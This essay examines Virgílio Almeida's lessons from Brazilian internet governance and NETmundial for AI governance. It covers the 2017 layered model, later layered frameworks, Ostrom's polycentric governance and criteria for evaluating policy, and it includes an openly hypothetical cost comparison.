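# Virgílio Almeida on what internet governance can teach the governance of AI

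## What Almeida took from CGI.br and NETmundial, 1995–2014

Virgílio Almeida, a Brazilian computer scientist, argues that people writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can learn from internet governance. Internet governance is the making of the rules, standards and institutions that shape how the internet runs and is used. Almeida, often with co-authors, draws two ideas from it. One is that governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics should decide together. The other is that many formally independent centres of decision can govern a shared system, which is called polycentric governance.

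Almeida came to the first idea while in office. According to the biography on his website, he was Brazil's National Secretary for Information Technology Policies from 2011 to 2015. He also chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and, in April 2014, NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. The biography also lists him as a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

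### Who makes the internet's rules

No single organisation runs the internet. ICANN, a non-profit, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other, and five regional registries hand out those addresses in their parts of the world. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write the standards by which networks exchange data. The internet relies on a few master records, including the root, which lists all top-level domains such as .br and .org. In 2014, ICANN kept these records under US government oversight, a job known as the "IANA functions".

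People have long disagreed about who should make such decisions. In multilateral governance, only governments decide, as in a treaty negotiation, and everyone else lobbies or watches. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics also take part in the decision. As the Internet Governance Project pointed out, governments at the UN's information society summit in Tunis wrote that international management of the internet "should be multilateral, transparent and democratic". The São Paulo text has "democratic, multistakeholder processes" in the same place.

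Brazil has practised multistakeholder internet governance since 1995, when CGI.br began. The October 2014 membership list in CGI.br's *NETmundial Declaração Multissetorial* (2014) has 21 names: nine from government, four from business, four from non-profit organisations, three from the scientific and technical community, and one internet expert. Almeida was one of the nine government members. Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt (2016), in *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, a study for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), count ten government members, which would still be one short of a majority. Minutes published by CGI.br (2025) show ministries, business, non-profits and scientists still meeting together eleven years later.

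CGI.br sets strategic guidelines for the internet in Brazil, proposes policy on its regulation, deliberates on questions about internet services that others refer to it, and adopts operating procedures. Benedicto Fonseca, a Brazilian ambassador, said that the committee works on the same principles as the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly gathering to discuss internet policy, but also decides some matters. His remarks come from a session recorded in the Forum's *The NETmundial Statement and the Evolution of the Internet Governance Ecosystem* (2015). Anastacio's study of the committee examines whether its seats give each sector real representation.

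### How NETmundial came about

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the agency's mass surveillance of digital communications. Its targets included Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras, and the phone of the country's president, Dilma Rousseff. Rousseff met CGI.br's board, then condemned the surveillance at the UN General Assembly in September and called for a framework of principles covering privacy, free speech and net neutrality (the rule that networks treat all traffic alike). On 7 October the internet's main technical organisations issued their own protest from Montevideo. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, visited Rousseff that month, and Brazil announced a global meeting.

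Then, in March 2014, the US government said it intended to give up its stewardship of the IANA functions. It required that the handover plan come out of a multistakeholder process, as a speaker recalled in Digital Watch's *The multi-stakeholder model*. So the people who gathered in São Paulo had a transfer of authority to discuss as well as a grievance.

The organisers had about six months to prepare and "started to work from a blank sheet", as Raúl Echeberría, who co-chaired the executive committee, told the Internet Governance Forum session. Almeida had four co-chairs, one each from academia, civil society, the technical community and the private sector. A High-Level Multistakeholder Committee of 27 handled the politics. A Brazilian minister chaired it, and the other members were representatives of 12 states, two officials from international organisations, and three people from each of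 those four sectors. The Executive Multistakeholder Committee set the agenda and wrote the first draft. Its initial 18 members were eight Brazilians named by CGI.br, nine people from other countries chosen by 1net, a new coalition of internet governance groups, and a UN official. Late in the process, two "special members" joined, one from Egypt's government and one from the European Commission. Brown and colleagues found no clear justification for adding them.

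### From open call to final text

The executive committee chose to build the text from public submissions. Between 14 February and 8 March 2014, it received 188 submissions from 46 countries, including 31 from the United States. The submissions differed on the basic question of who should be responsible for public policy for the internet. According to the secretariat's *Content Contribution Summary* (2014), a clear majority treated it as a responsibility of states, while others called for every sector to take part on an equal footing.

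Two drafting groups turned this into a document. Their working rule, which the committee never published, was to take up issues that many submissions mentioned and to keep a paragraph only if the whole committee agreed on it and could reasonably expect the plenary to agree. The draft went online for a week on 15 April. Readers could comment on particular passages, and 280 contributors left 1,370 comments. The secretariat published a digest of the comments on 22 April, and the meeting opened the next morning.

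Attendance figures for NETmundial vary. In a press release, the organisers reported 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including those who joined remotely (NETmundial, 2014). Drake and Price (2014), in *Beyond NETmundial*, give 1,229. The balance between sectors is even less clear. Almeida told the final plenary that governments made up 19 per cent of more than 900 people, according to the transcript in NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014). Two months later, in London, he presented figures in which governments made up 38.5 per cent of 1,229 participants, over twice the share of any other group. If the later figure is more accurate, participation was much less balanced than his closing speech implied.

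NETmundial used separate microphones and a time limit to treat participants equally. The hall had four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for technical and academic people, and one for governments and international organisations. The chair took a speaker from each in turn, then a contribution from remote participants, many of whom followed from 33 hubs in 23 countries. Everyone had two minutes at most, with a timer on display, and ministers queued like everyone else. In most UN processes, governments speak first and for longer. Equality at NETmundial was still limited, as governments took 26 of the 31 speaking slots in the opening ceremony and only eight hours of the two days went to working on the text.

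In the evening the drafting groups revised the document in a room open to observers, with each change visible on a screen. Only session chairs and designated advisers could speak. The High-Level Committee then reviewed the result before the closing plenary, again with observers present, and here the text changed in ways that people still complained about years later. Brown and colleagues trace the edits to their sources:

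- ICANN obtained weaker wording on the separation of its policy-making from the IANA functions.
- The US government had some text on mass surveillance deleted.
- The Brazilian government added a reference to the "respective roles and responsibilities" of stakeholders, a formula that leaves room for states to claim the larger role.
- The French government changed the passage on the liability of intermediaries (companies that carry or host other people's content), adding a mention of economic growth that some read as a nod to copyright enforcement.

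Two readers then read the document aloud, and Almeida asked the hall to accept it by acclamation. The hall stood and applauded.

The statement published by NETmundial (2014) is not binding. Its first part sets out principles: the same human rights online as offline, privacy, an unfragmented network, open standards, and a governance process that is multistakeholder, transparent, accountable and consensus-driven "to the extent possible". The second part, a roadmap, calls for a stronger Internet Governance Forum with stable funding, multistakeholder bodies at national level, and an IANA handover by September 2015 that people beyond ICANN's own community would help to design. Drake and Price's volume calls the roadmap "a rather slight text", three and a half pages long. The statement also lists issues the meeting could not settle, including net neutrality and the meaning of "equal footing", the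 question on which the submissions had split.

This vagueness helped the statement win praise from both the United States and China, since it did not decide between their positions. The US delegation congratulated Brazil in NTIA's *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial* (2014). In June, China's minister Lu Wei also welcomed the São Paulo consensus at the London meeting transcribed in ICANN's *Encontro Governamental de Alto Nível* (2014), and in the same speech he insisted on respect for each state's sovereignty over the internet.

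### The lessons Almeida drew

In *The Evolution of Internet Governance*, an article in *IEEE Internet Computing*, Almeida (2014) discusses lessons from preparing and running NETmundial. The article's premise is that governance processes matter more as the world depends more on the internet. Almeida cites it in a later essay for the view that internet governance relies on democratic, multistakeholder processes in which all groups take part meaningfully and accountably.

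In August 2014 the World Economic Forum, ICANN and others were planning a follow-up to NETmundial, called the NETmundial Initiative. In *How to manage the internet from the bottom up*, Almeida (2014) argued that to be credible it had to include everyone concerned, grow from the bottom up, use existing forums and processes, and take account of what each kind of stakeholder needs. He was not asking for a new central authority, and he had told NETmundial's closing session that the São Paulo outcome should "feed in other processes". The outcome had no legal force, which he defended by calling it "a statement that binds us together".

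In his preface to the published statement, he went further and called the meeting "undeniable proof of the value of multistakeholder participation". One meeting cannot prove that much, but this one did show that such a large and varied group could agree on a text in half a year, which, as Brown and colleagues note, people had thought unfeasible.

### Dissent and criticism

Four speakers objected as soon as the applause ended. Russia's delegate said that nobody could tell how the organisers had chosen the committee or picked which comments to use, and that Russia would not consider implementing the document. India's delegate had seen the revised text only "a little while ago" and had no mandate to accept it without consulting at home. Cuba wanted such discussions held at the United Nations. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less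 Than Rough Consensus* (2014), Russia's neglected proposals also included a UN mechanism for internet policy. Even so, the APC researchers later confirmed a good part of Russia's complaint about procedure.

The fourth objector, Niels ten Oever, spoke for a group of civil society organisations, which the format was meant to include. They were disappointed that the text did not acknowledge net neutrality, did not denounce mass surveillance firmly enough, and left due process safeguards out of the passage on intermediaries. Christoph Steck, speaking for the private sector, replied in effect that nobody gets everything they want in such a process.

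Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project thought this reply missed the point. In *Moving multistakeholderism forward* (Internet Policy Review, 2014), she granted that all groups had presented their views on an equal footing, but objected that a few powerful players overrode widely supported text on net neutrality, surveillance and access to knowledge in the final hours. Equal speaking time does little for a group that has no say over the final text. Without checks and balances, she argued, the process reproduces the inequalities that people bring to it, and the result is still labelled multistakeholder. Civil society also gives something up by taking part, because its strength lies in taking uncompromising positions in public, and negotiation calls for discretion and compromise.

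The APC study's account of the late edits supports her claims about surveillance and intermediaries. It is less clear whether she is right about net neutrality, since the statement records "diverging views" on whether to name it as a principle.

Brown and colleagues also surveyed registered participants. Of those who answered, 88 per cent thought the committees had strengthened multistakeholder participation at least somewhat, and 89 per cent found it helpful to have a draft before the meeting. But 47 per cent did not know who had written that draft, and only 27 per cent thought the sectors had equal representation in the on-site drafting. In a comparison of the submissions with the final statement, those from governments were closest to it and those from academics were furthest from it. I would not treat this alone as a measure of influence, because a diplomat was advising the drafters on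 language that governments had already agreed elsewhere, so some resemblance was likely anyway.

### What another process could copy

Much of the method would work for other subjects. An organiser can invite submissions before writing anything, publish all of them, put out a draft for comment passage by passage, rotate speakers by sector under one time limit, and revise the text on a screen in an open room. The meeting adopted its text by rough consensus, which allows a text to pass despite objections once the objectors have been heard. This let the meeting finish without claiming that Russia or India had agreed. In the survey, 55 per cent accepted rough consensus.

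The known defects are fairly easy to fix. The APC study recommends announcing the drafting rules and the make-up of the drafting teams in advance, adding subject experts to those teams, and allowing more time for comment. Of the respondents, 58 per cent wanted another public round on the outcome document, which would have shown the High-Level Committee's edits to the people they affected and given India's delegate time to consult. In 2024, the participants in NETmundial+10 declared that the 2014 process principles had stood the test of time.

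Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Brazil had CGI.br, a standing committee nearly twenty years old that could supply members, a secretariat and part of the money. NETmundial's text was also non-binding, though Fonseca told the Internet Governance Forum session that many participants still found it very difficult to endorse. Parties have far more reason to fight over the final edit when a text creates enforceable duties, and that was the stage at which NETmundial stopped treating participants equally.

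## The 2017 layered model for governing AI

Three years after NETmundial, Almeida turned from the internet to AI with *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, a compressed five-page article written with Urs Gasser, then executive director of the Berkman Klein Center. Gasser and Almeida (2017) suggest that people designing rules for AI could take inspiration from the way internet governance developed, which they call one option among many.

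The Center was moving into AI at the time. In January 2017 donors put $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with the Center and the MIT Media Lab as its anchor institutions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* (2024), the work focused on self-driving cars, algorithms in criminal justice, and the quality of information in the media. Gasser co-led the Center's part.

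Almeida was a visiting professor at Harvard and a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center in late 2016. On 2 December he moderated a panel called "Digital Democracy: the Role of Algorithms" at a workshop there. The Center's *Algorithms, Law and Society* (2016) names the speakers and lists the accountability of algorithms among his research interests, but includes no recording or summary of his remarks. The record of his talks at the Center from 2016 to 2018 has no more detail, so the article is better evidence of what he thought.

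Gasser and Almeida's model starts from the already familiar idea that governments, civil society, the private sector and academia "must be at the table". The Internet Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* had called in April 2017 for all stakeholders to take part in debates about AI.

### Three problems behind the list of issues

Writers on AI policy in 2017 often drew up lists of issues. Gasser and Almeida summarise one by the law professor Ryan Calo, which includes bias, autonomous weapons, safety certification, privacy, and the loss of tax revenue if robots replace workers. They wanted to identify the structural problems that make all these issues hard to regulate, and they name three.

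- **Information asymmetries.** Only a few experts understand how AI systems work, and the systems are often inscrutable, so developers know far more than consumers or policymakers. Governance therefore has to include ways of improving everyone's understanding of AI in the settings where people use it.
- **Finding normative consensus.** AI has large benefits as well as risks, design choices trade some of these against others, and countries differ in what they value. Governance therefore has to give stakeholders room to weigh costs and benefits and look for agreement. Where they still differ, their frameworks should be interoperable, meaning able to work together without being identical.
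- **Government mismatches.** Even people who understood AI and agreed on their aims would struggle to find effective, efficient and legitimate ways to achieve them. The technology is uncertain and complex, and digital technology already strains ordinary lawmaking. The article attaches no explicit requirement to this problem, but the rest of it implies one, which is to combine several kinds of instrument and share responsibility for them.

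Because of these problems, they reject "simple state-centric, command-and-control regulatory schemes", in which a government sets a rule and punishes whoever breaks it. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. Such a regulator must understand what it regulates, have a settled standard to enforce, and have tools that work on the target, and each of the three problems removes one of these conditions. As alternatives, they point to the governance of the internet, nanotechnology and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), and they mention polycentric governance among the theories that could help.

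The model still leaves the state with plenty to do. Gasser and Almeida expect governments to legislate eventually, and they want any new model to fit within existing law, particularly human rights law. Their case is also weaker on the information gap than on the other two problems. If developers know much more than regulators, one obvious remedy is a law requiring developers to disclose what they know, and only a state can pass it.

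### Where the layers come from

The article takes its account of modularity, nearly word for word, from Yoo's 2013 law review article *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*. Engineers make a complex system manageable by dividing it into modules. They group tasks that depend heavily on each other and draw the boundaries where there is little dependence. Modules interact only through an interface, a fixed specification of what passes between them. Everything else stays hidden inside the module. Yoo's example is a printer with a USB port. The computer sends data in the same agreed format whether the printer is a laser or an inkjet, so the manufacturer can redesign the printer without anyone changing the computer.

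Layering stacks the modules so that each layer serves the one above it, uses the one below it, and may not bypass either. The best-known example is the Open System Interconnection (OSI) model of the late 1970s, which divides the work of a computer network into seven layers. Yoo explains the principle with an office memo. The sender puts it in an internal envelope, the mail room puts that in a postal envelope, and the post office puts that in a shipping container. At each stage the handlers read only the outside. At the other end people unpack everything in reverse order, and the recipient gets the memo unchanged. Email travels in much the same way, with each layer of software adding its own address label without changing the contents.

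The article's other example is Clark (2010), *Characterizing Cyberspace*, which divided cyberspace into four layers: physical devices at the bottom, then the logical building blocks that make up services, then information, then people. David Clark, who had been a leading designer of the internet's protocols, used these layers mainly to make analysts look in several places. An attacker can destroy equipment, compromise software, corrupt information or corrupt a person, so a defender has to think about all four. Clark warned that this was not layering in the strict sense, where upper layers depend on lower ones and never the reverse. The relationship between his layers is "much less precise", because people use information but also create it.

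Gasser and Almeida take from both sources a description of the technology, but nothing about who makes its rules. Internet governance itself appears mainly in the article's call for many participants and its list of alternatives to command and control. The article does not mention CGI.br, NETmundial or ICANN.

### The three layers

The layered model sits between society and AI applications. Its bottom layer, the **technical layer**, covers algorithms and data. It includes both physical systems, such as self-driving cars, and software, such as medical diagnosis tools. Gasser and Almeida cite Oxford researchers who warned that separate rules for algorithms, AI and robotics could treat connected problems as unrelated. The governance instruments at this layer are standards and principles for building systems. Gasser and Almeida take five principles from a 2016 research seminar at Dagstuhl in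 Germany: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Seminar participants also proposed an accompanying social impact statement. For data, Gasser and Almeida add rules on collection, use and management that guard against discrimination based on race, sex, disability and similar characteristics.

The **ethical layer** covers concerns that apply to every kind of AI system. People can judge what an algorithm does against general principles, such as those drawn from human rights or those published by the engineering association IEEE.

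The **social and legal layer** covers creating institutions and assigning responsibility for regulation. The main example is legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for a public body that would define AI, run a certification process, and exempt some research from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Specific legal norms could build on the principles developed in the other two layers and on existing national and international law. At the regional level, the article credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with a limited "right to explanation" of automated decisions. This example is weaker than it looks, because the paper cited for it is titled *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* in that regulation.

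In the near term, Gasser and Almeida would concentrate on standards and principles for algorithms. In the medium and long term, states could legislate for "mature AI applications". Gasser and Almeida would also hold some measures back unless an application's risks are substantial and concrete, because regulating any industry ahead of time is difficult and AI was still developing. They give no test for when an application is mature, although a company that wants to delay a law would have an incentive to argue that its product is not yet mature.

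The article closes with a single sentence proposing a global oversight body for AI. As long as there is no international legal framework, this body could be "the curator of global principles and emerging norms", possibly in the form of a multistakeholder committee. The article doesn't specify who would appoint the members, how they would reach decisions, or what would happen if a company ignored them. Even the basic role is unclear, since a curator collects and updates principles while an oversight body checks whether people follow them. Almeida could have supplied some of this detail from his time at CGI.br.

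### Insurance prices in all three layers

Gasser and Almeida illustrate the ethical layer with an insurer whose AI application analyses company data and charges a certain group higher premiums, based on variables such as gender or age. They judge that this violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. The steps that follow are additions to the article's example.

In the technical layer, auditability would require the insurer to record which variables go into each premium and to let an outside examiner compare prices between groups. Deleting gender from the data would not be enough, because occupation or type of car can stand in for it. Two of the five principles, accuracy and fairness, would also conflict. Age often predicts claims, so removing it can make prices more equal but less accurate. The technical layer has no rule for choosing between the two principles.

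The ethical layer ought to settle this, and the article concludes that equal treatment should prevail. Yet many people who object to pricing by gender accept that a 70-year-old pays more for life insurance than a 30-year-old. A general principle of fairness is not enough to determine whether they are wrong, so the problem of normative consensus recurs within a single industry.

Someone with authority then has to decide, and that decision belongs to the social and legal layer. A legislature could ban gender as a pricing factor, allow age within limits, and make the insurer liable even if it bought the software from another firm. A regulator could certify pricing systems and hear complaints. If this law comes years after the principles, customers depend until then on the insurer's goodwill and whatever existing discrimination law covers.

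### How far the analogy with networks holds

Suppose the legislature goes further and forbids insurers to collect data on gender. The examiner can no longer compare premiums for men and women directly, so a change in the legal layer has disabled a check in the technical layer. Network layers are designed to prevent such effects. A household can replace its copper line with fibre and keep the same email program because the interface between the layers stays the same.

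The AI layers have no such interfaces. They sort norms and institutions by type, and a change in one layer can force changes in those above or below it. Gasser and Almeida describe the layers as "interacting". The model therefore lacks the main benefit of modularity, which is that people working on one part can ignore most of what happens in the rest. Certification comes closest to an interface. If a regulator checked only whether a system had passed a defined set of tests, engineers could rewrite the code freely as long as it still passed. The article mentions certification as part of Scherer's proposal but does not develop it as an interface.

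The order of the layers is also a matter of choice. *Concepts of AIWS and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) presents a seven-layer model from a project founded in the same month the article appeared. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7 Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* places ethics below technology in this model, whereas Gasser and Almeida put it above. Either order is workable, unlike on the internet, where an email program has to sit above the cable.

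Yoo warned that engineering concepts can give "a veneer of technological legitimacy" to a normative claim. His warning applies to the layered model's claim that legislation should come later. That may be good advice, but it needs its own defence, because drawing law as the top layer of a stack doesn't show that it should come later.

Gasser and Almeida claim only that the model is a "helpful heuristic", and it is a good way to find gaps. For example, an insurer with a code of ethics for pricing could go through the layers and notice that it has no method of auditing its prices, and that nobody has the power to order a refund. The model also supports the view that engineers can begin work on standards before lawmakers have agreed on anything.

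### A later scheme that divides the industry

*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, stays closer to the internet precedent. Sabbah and Uziel, who work on AI at Israel's National Digital Agency, start from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's 2000 division of the internet into infrastructure, logical and content layers, and from a 2016 ICANN chart of the organisations involved in different parts of internet governance. They divide the AI industry and its uses into three layers. The infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud computing. The logical layer contains models, software frameworks and the protocols that connect AI systems. The social layer contains applications and the people and organisations that use them.

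| Scheme | Layers, from top to bottom | What it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | People; information; logical; physical | Cyberspace |
| Gasser and Almeida | Social and legal; ethical; technical | Norms and institutions for AI |
| Sabbah and Uziel | Social; logical; infrastructure | The AI industry and its uses |

Sabbah and Uziel can use their layers to tell laws apart. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly targets developers of the most advanced models, so they place it in the logical layer. They place the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk applications mostly in the social layer, and its transparency rules for foundation models (large models that other products build on) in the logical layer. In the 2017 model, both laws would go into the same social and legal layer.

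A separate layer for models matters more now than it would have in 2017. Gasser and Almeida were writing about "weak" AI, systems built for a narrow task such as recognising a voice or reading a scan. In those systems, the model and the application were much the same thing. Now thousands of applications from different companies can use the same general-purpose model.

The layers in this scheme aren't cleanly separated either. Sabbah and Uziel point out that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, combine a model's planning with actions inside applications. Data also crosses layers, because what people do in the social layer becomes training data for models. A rule about fair outcomes may therefore force a developer to change that data, much as in the insurance case. Sabbah and Uziel mention Gasser's ethical layer but prefer a simpler division that matches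 how companies see the industry.

The two schemes work well together because one identifies the part of the industry a rule applies to and the other identifies the kind of rule. The insurer's pricing tool belongs to the social layer and may run on another company's model from the logical layer. Both the tool and the model could be subject to technical standards, ethical principles and law.

The Lawfare scheme also raises the question of who gains power by controlling the key components, which Clark thought more interesting than the layers themselves. The internet's logical layer rests on open standards that anyone may use. In AI, as Sabbah and Uziel observe, proprietary models from a few firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, dominate that layer. The 2017 model cannot represent this difference. It matters to the proposed committee because a curator of norms would depend on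 the cooperation of a handful of companies that could carry on without it.

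## Polycentric governance and the limits of the internet precedent, 2018–2022

In their 2017 article, Gasser and Almeida mentioned polycentric governance among the theories that could help govern AI, but did not explain it. Over the next five years, Almeida developed the idea, first with the political scientist Fernando Filgueiras and then with Gasser again. He also became more cautious about copying the internet's institutions.

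### Ostrom on shared resources

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of the problem in 1968. In his example, herders share a pasture that is open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Many readers concluded that either private owners or a government had to take control of such resources.

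Ostrom pointed out that Hardin's pasture had no rules, whereas the users of real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often make their own. She called all three common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Her group compared dozens of published cases and found that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems.

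She first looked for the specific rules behind success, and gave up because they varied too much from place to place. The long-lasting systems did share some broader features, which she called design principles. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies all eight to AI:

- The resource, and the group of people entitled to use it, have clear boundaries.
- Rules on taking from the resource fit local conditions and match the rules on contributing to it.
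- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties are proportionate to the offence.
- Users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply.
- Governments accept the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, smaller bodies nest inside larger ones.

Ostrom also tested cooperation in the laboratory. Eight people each divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 64, and players who could not talk put in even more. Returns rose sharply when players could talk face to face. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines reached 90 per cent of the best possible return, even after paying the fines.

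Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many cities and agencies provided services side by side. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge them. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied policing and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. But areas with only a few providers of radio communication and crime laboratories did better, so the best size for a decision-making centre depends on the task.

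The 1961 definition requires only that the centres be formally independent. Whether they work as a system depends on whether they take each other into account, make contracts, or have somewhere to settle disputes. A field with forty uncoordinated regulators would have many centres but might still be as chaotic as the reformers feared.

### The digital world as a commons

In *Governance for the Digital World*, Filgueiras and Almeida (2021) apply these ideas to the internet, platforms, algorithms and data together. In their subtitle, *Neither More State nor More Market*, they reject the two remedies that Hardin's readers had favoured. They describe two competing views of the digital world, one as a global commons where people share knowledge across national borders and the other as a set of services that a few companies and countries control.

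They borrow Hardin's story as a metaphor and treat misinformation, targeted political adverts, extremist videos and biased algorithms as pollution of a common resource. Hardin saw pollution as overgrazing in reverse, since the polluter puts something harmful in instead of taking something useful out, but the incentive is the same. A platform that spreads a sensational false story keeps the advertising revenue, while everyone shares the harm when the public no longer knows what to believe.

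The pollution metaphor fits some of these polluters better than others. An algorithm that unfairly refuses someone a loan harms that person directly, which is more like ordinary discrimination than pollution. Misinformation spreads its harm more widely, but people disagree about what it is, often along political lines, whereas chemists can measure mercury in water without taking sides. Anyone governing the information commons would first have to settle what counts as pollution.

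In a review of the book, the Brazilian social anthropologist Rafael Evangelista (2021) summarises its institutional proposal as a set of polycentric structures with no central authority, in which decision processes overlap and organisations at several levels combine. Applied to disinformation, this could mean that an electoral court limits political adverts, a data protection authority restricts how campaigns target voters, platforms moderate posts, and independent researchers check the platforms' work. If a platform did nothing, the court could still act. But the bodies may issue contradictory orders, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

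Filgueiras and Almeida also argue that multistakeholder bodies are not enough and need elements of collaborative governance. In public administration, collaborative governance usually means that public agencies and outside groups work on a shared problem over time, build trust, and help carry out what they agree on. NETmundial had little of this, because the meeting ended once participants had accepted a text.

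They argue that publishing an algorithm's source code would achieve little, because systems change as they learn from data, and even experts struggle to follow several complex systems stacked on each other. They want those responsible for a system to explain where its data came from, which variables it uses, how it classifies and predicts, and why it reached a particular decision, with independent supervisors to check. Under such rules, a user could find out why a social network recommended a certain video.

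Ostrom's evidence gives only limited support to the larger scheme. Cooperation flourished in groups with clear membership whose members could talk to each other. The digital world has billions of users who are mostly strangers, like the players who overused the shared resource. Her remedy for scale is to nest small bodies inside larger ones, but someone has to build the small bodies first. Filgueiras and Almeida call their answers "still initial and provocative" and do not claim to have a complete one.

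### What the internet's history shows

In *Futures of Digital Governance* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), Gasser and Almeida find few new forms of governance in the history of the internet. They consider ICANN the most remarkable example, and the most controversial. A later example is the board Facebook set up to review its content decisions, though the board's legitimacy remains contested. For privacy, copyright, tax, child safety, misinformation and much else, societies mostly reused existing forms. They think even the EU's data protection law follows "beaten paths" with a few innovative tweaks. Germany and Singapore passed conventional top-down laws against harmful or false content, with mixed results.

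Gasser and Almeida worry that this habit creates a path dependency for AI, in which earlier choices limit later ones. They expect AI's problems to be too large and too different for traditional means, and they see recent calls to break up technology companies or make platforms liable for users' posts as further examples of the habit.

This weakens the case for simply transferring the internet model. The kind of governance Almeida practised at CGI.br and NETmundial was the exception even on the internet, where ordinary legislation dealt with most disputes between companies and the public. ICANN also had an unusually favourable task, because every network benefits when each address is unique, whereas a company gets no such benefit from having to disclose how its AI model works. Copying ICANN for AI would also mean reusing an old form, a habit Gasser and Almeida warn against. The multistakeholder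 committee they suggested in 2017 is open to the same criticism.

They also distinguish process innovations from substantive ones. Those of the internet era were mostly process innovations, which changed who takes part and how they decide. For AI, they expect the main innovations to be substantive and to come from new combinations of social and technical knowledge. One of their examples is a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured bias in automated facial analysis. The results gave campaigners evidence against certain uses of facial recognition and informed public policy.

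A regulator could also write such a test into a rule that lets police buy a system only if its error rates for different groups stay within a limit. Engineers would have to design the test, and lawyers, social scientists and the people whom the police scan would have to help choose the limit. Even a committee with balanced representation could not write this rule until someone had worked out how to measure the errors.

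Gasser and Almeida want a large public investment, supported by philanthropy and business, in connected centres where people from different disciplines can experiment and produce more ideas of this kind. Universities would lead, and would train policymakers to follow both technical and social arguments. They point out that universities helped to create ICANN and brought "rough consensus and running code" to the IETF. That slogan blurs their distinction, because it combines a way of deciding with a technical test of whether the proposal works.

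They take their theory from Ostrom's *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). Ostrom preferred encouraging polycentric efforts to relying only on global ones, but she was writing mainly about climate change. A city that cuts its emissions reduces the total a little, whatever other cities do, and often gets cleaner air as well. But a city that regulates AI strictly may achieve less if developers can serve its residents from elsewhere. A large market such as the EU has more influence because companies do not want to lose access to it.

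Gasser and Almeida don't give enough support for their charge of path dependency. Legislatures do keep passing laws, but this may be because laws bind everyone and voters can remove the people who wrote them. To show path dependency, the article would have to identify better options that earlier choices had closed off.

Almeida had first-hand reasons for caution. In *Virgílio Almeida*, a 2022 interview with the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, he recalled an article he wrote in 2016 with data protection expert Danilo Doneda. "We wanted to apply the ideas of internet governance to algorithms," he said, through multisectoral commissions in each country that would set rules in advance. Asked whether it had worked, he replied: "No, because the problem remains." He mentioned no country that had set up such a commission, so his answer is stronger evidence of a lack of uptake than of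 how the commissions would perform.

One of Almeida's students found that people could enter YouTube's political communities as centrists and become radicalised, but the researchers could not identify the algorithm's role. Almeida blamed secrecy. "We can't see what's behind it because companies don't share how the algorithms work," he said. Engineers who write internet standards have less difficulty with this because the standards are public documents.

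### How to tell whether governance works

To judge whether old forms of governance are failing, someone has to measure their results, and Almeida had already complained that hardly anyone did. His essay "Evaluating digital governance strategies" appeared in November 2019, in *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation*, edited by Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues for the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. Almeida asks governance bodies to compare their options before acting, by three criteria from a 2012 OECD paper by Cary Coglianese:

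- **Impact**, or how much a policy improves the conditions it is meant to improve.
- **Cost-effectiveness**, which Almeida explains simply as the cost of implementing a policy. Economists usually mean the cost per unit of improvement.
- **Net benefits**, or which of several policies yields the most once costs are subtracted.

His example for the second criterion is a rule requiring certification of critical algorithms. He does not develop it, but a case from his 2022 interview can illustrate it. American researchers found that a hospital algorithm set lower treatment budgets for black patients than for equally ill white patients. Suppose a law required hospitals to use only certified programs. The figures that follow are invented.

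In hospitals under the scheme, wrongly low budgets fall from 10,000 a year to 6,000. In similar hospitals outside it, they fall from 10,000 to 9,000 over the same period because software is improving anyway. Certification has therefore prevented 3,000 wrong decisions a year, though a regulator who looked only at the certified hospitals would have claimed 4,000. A cheaper rule to compare it with would require companies to publish their error rates for each group of patients. The comparison assumes that society values each prevented error at $25,000.

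| | Certification | Publishing error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions prevented per year | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per year | $30 million | $10 million |
| Cost per decision prevented | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Net benefit per year | $45 million | $40 million |

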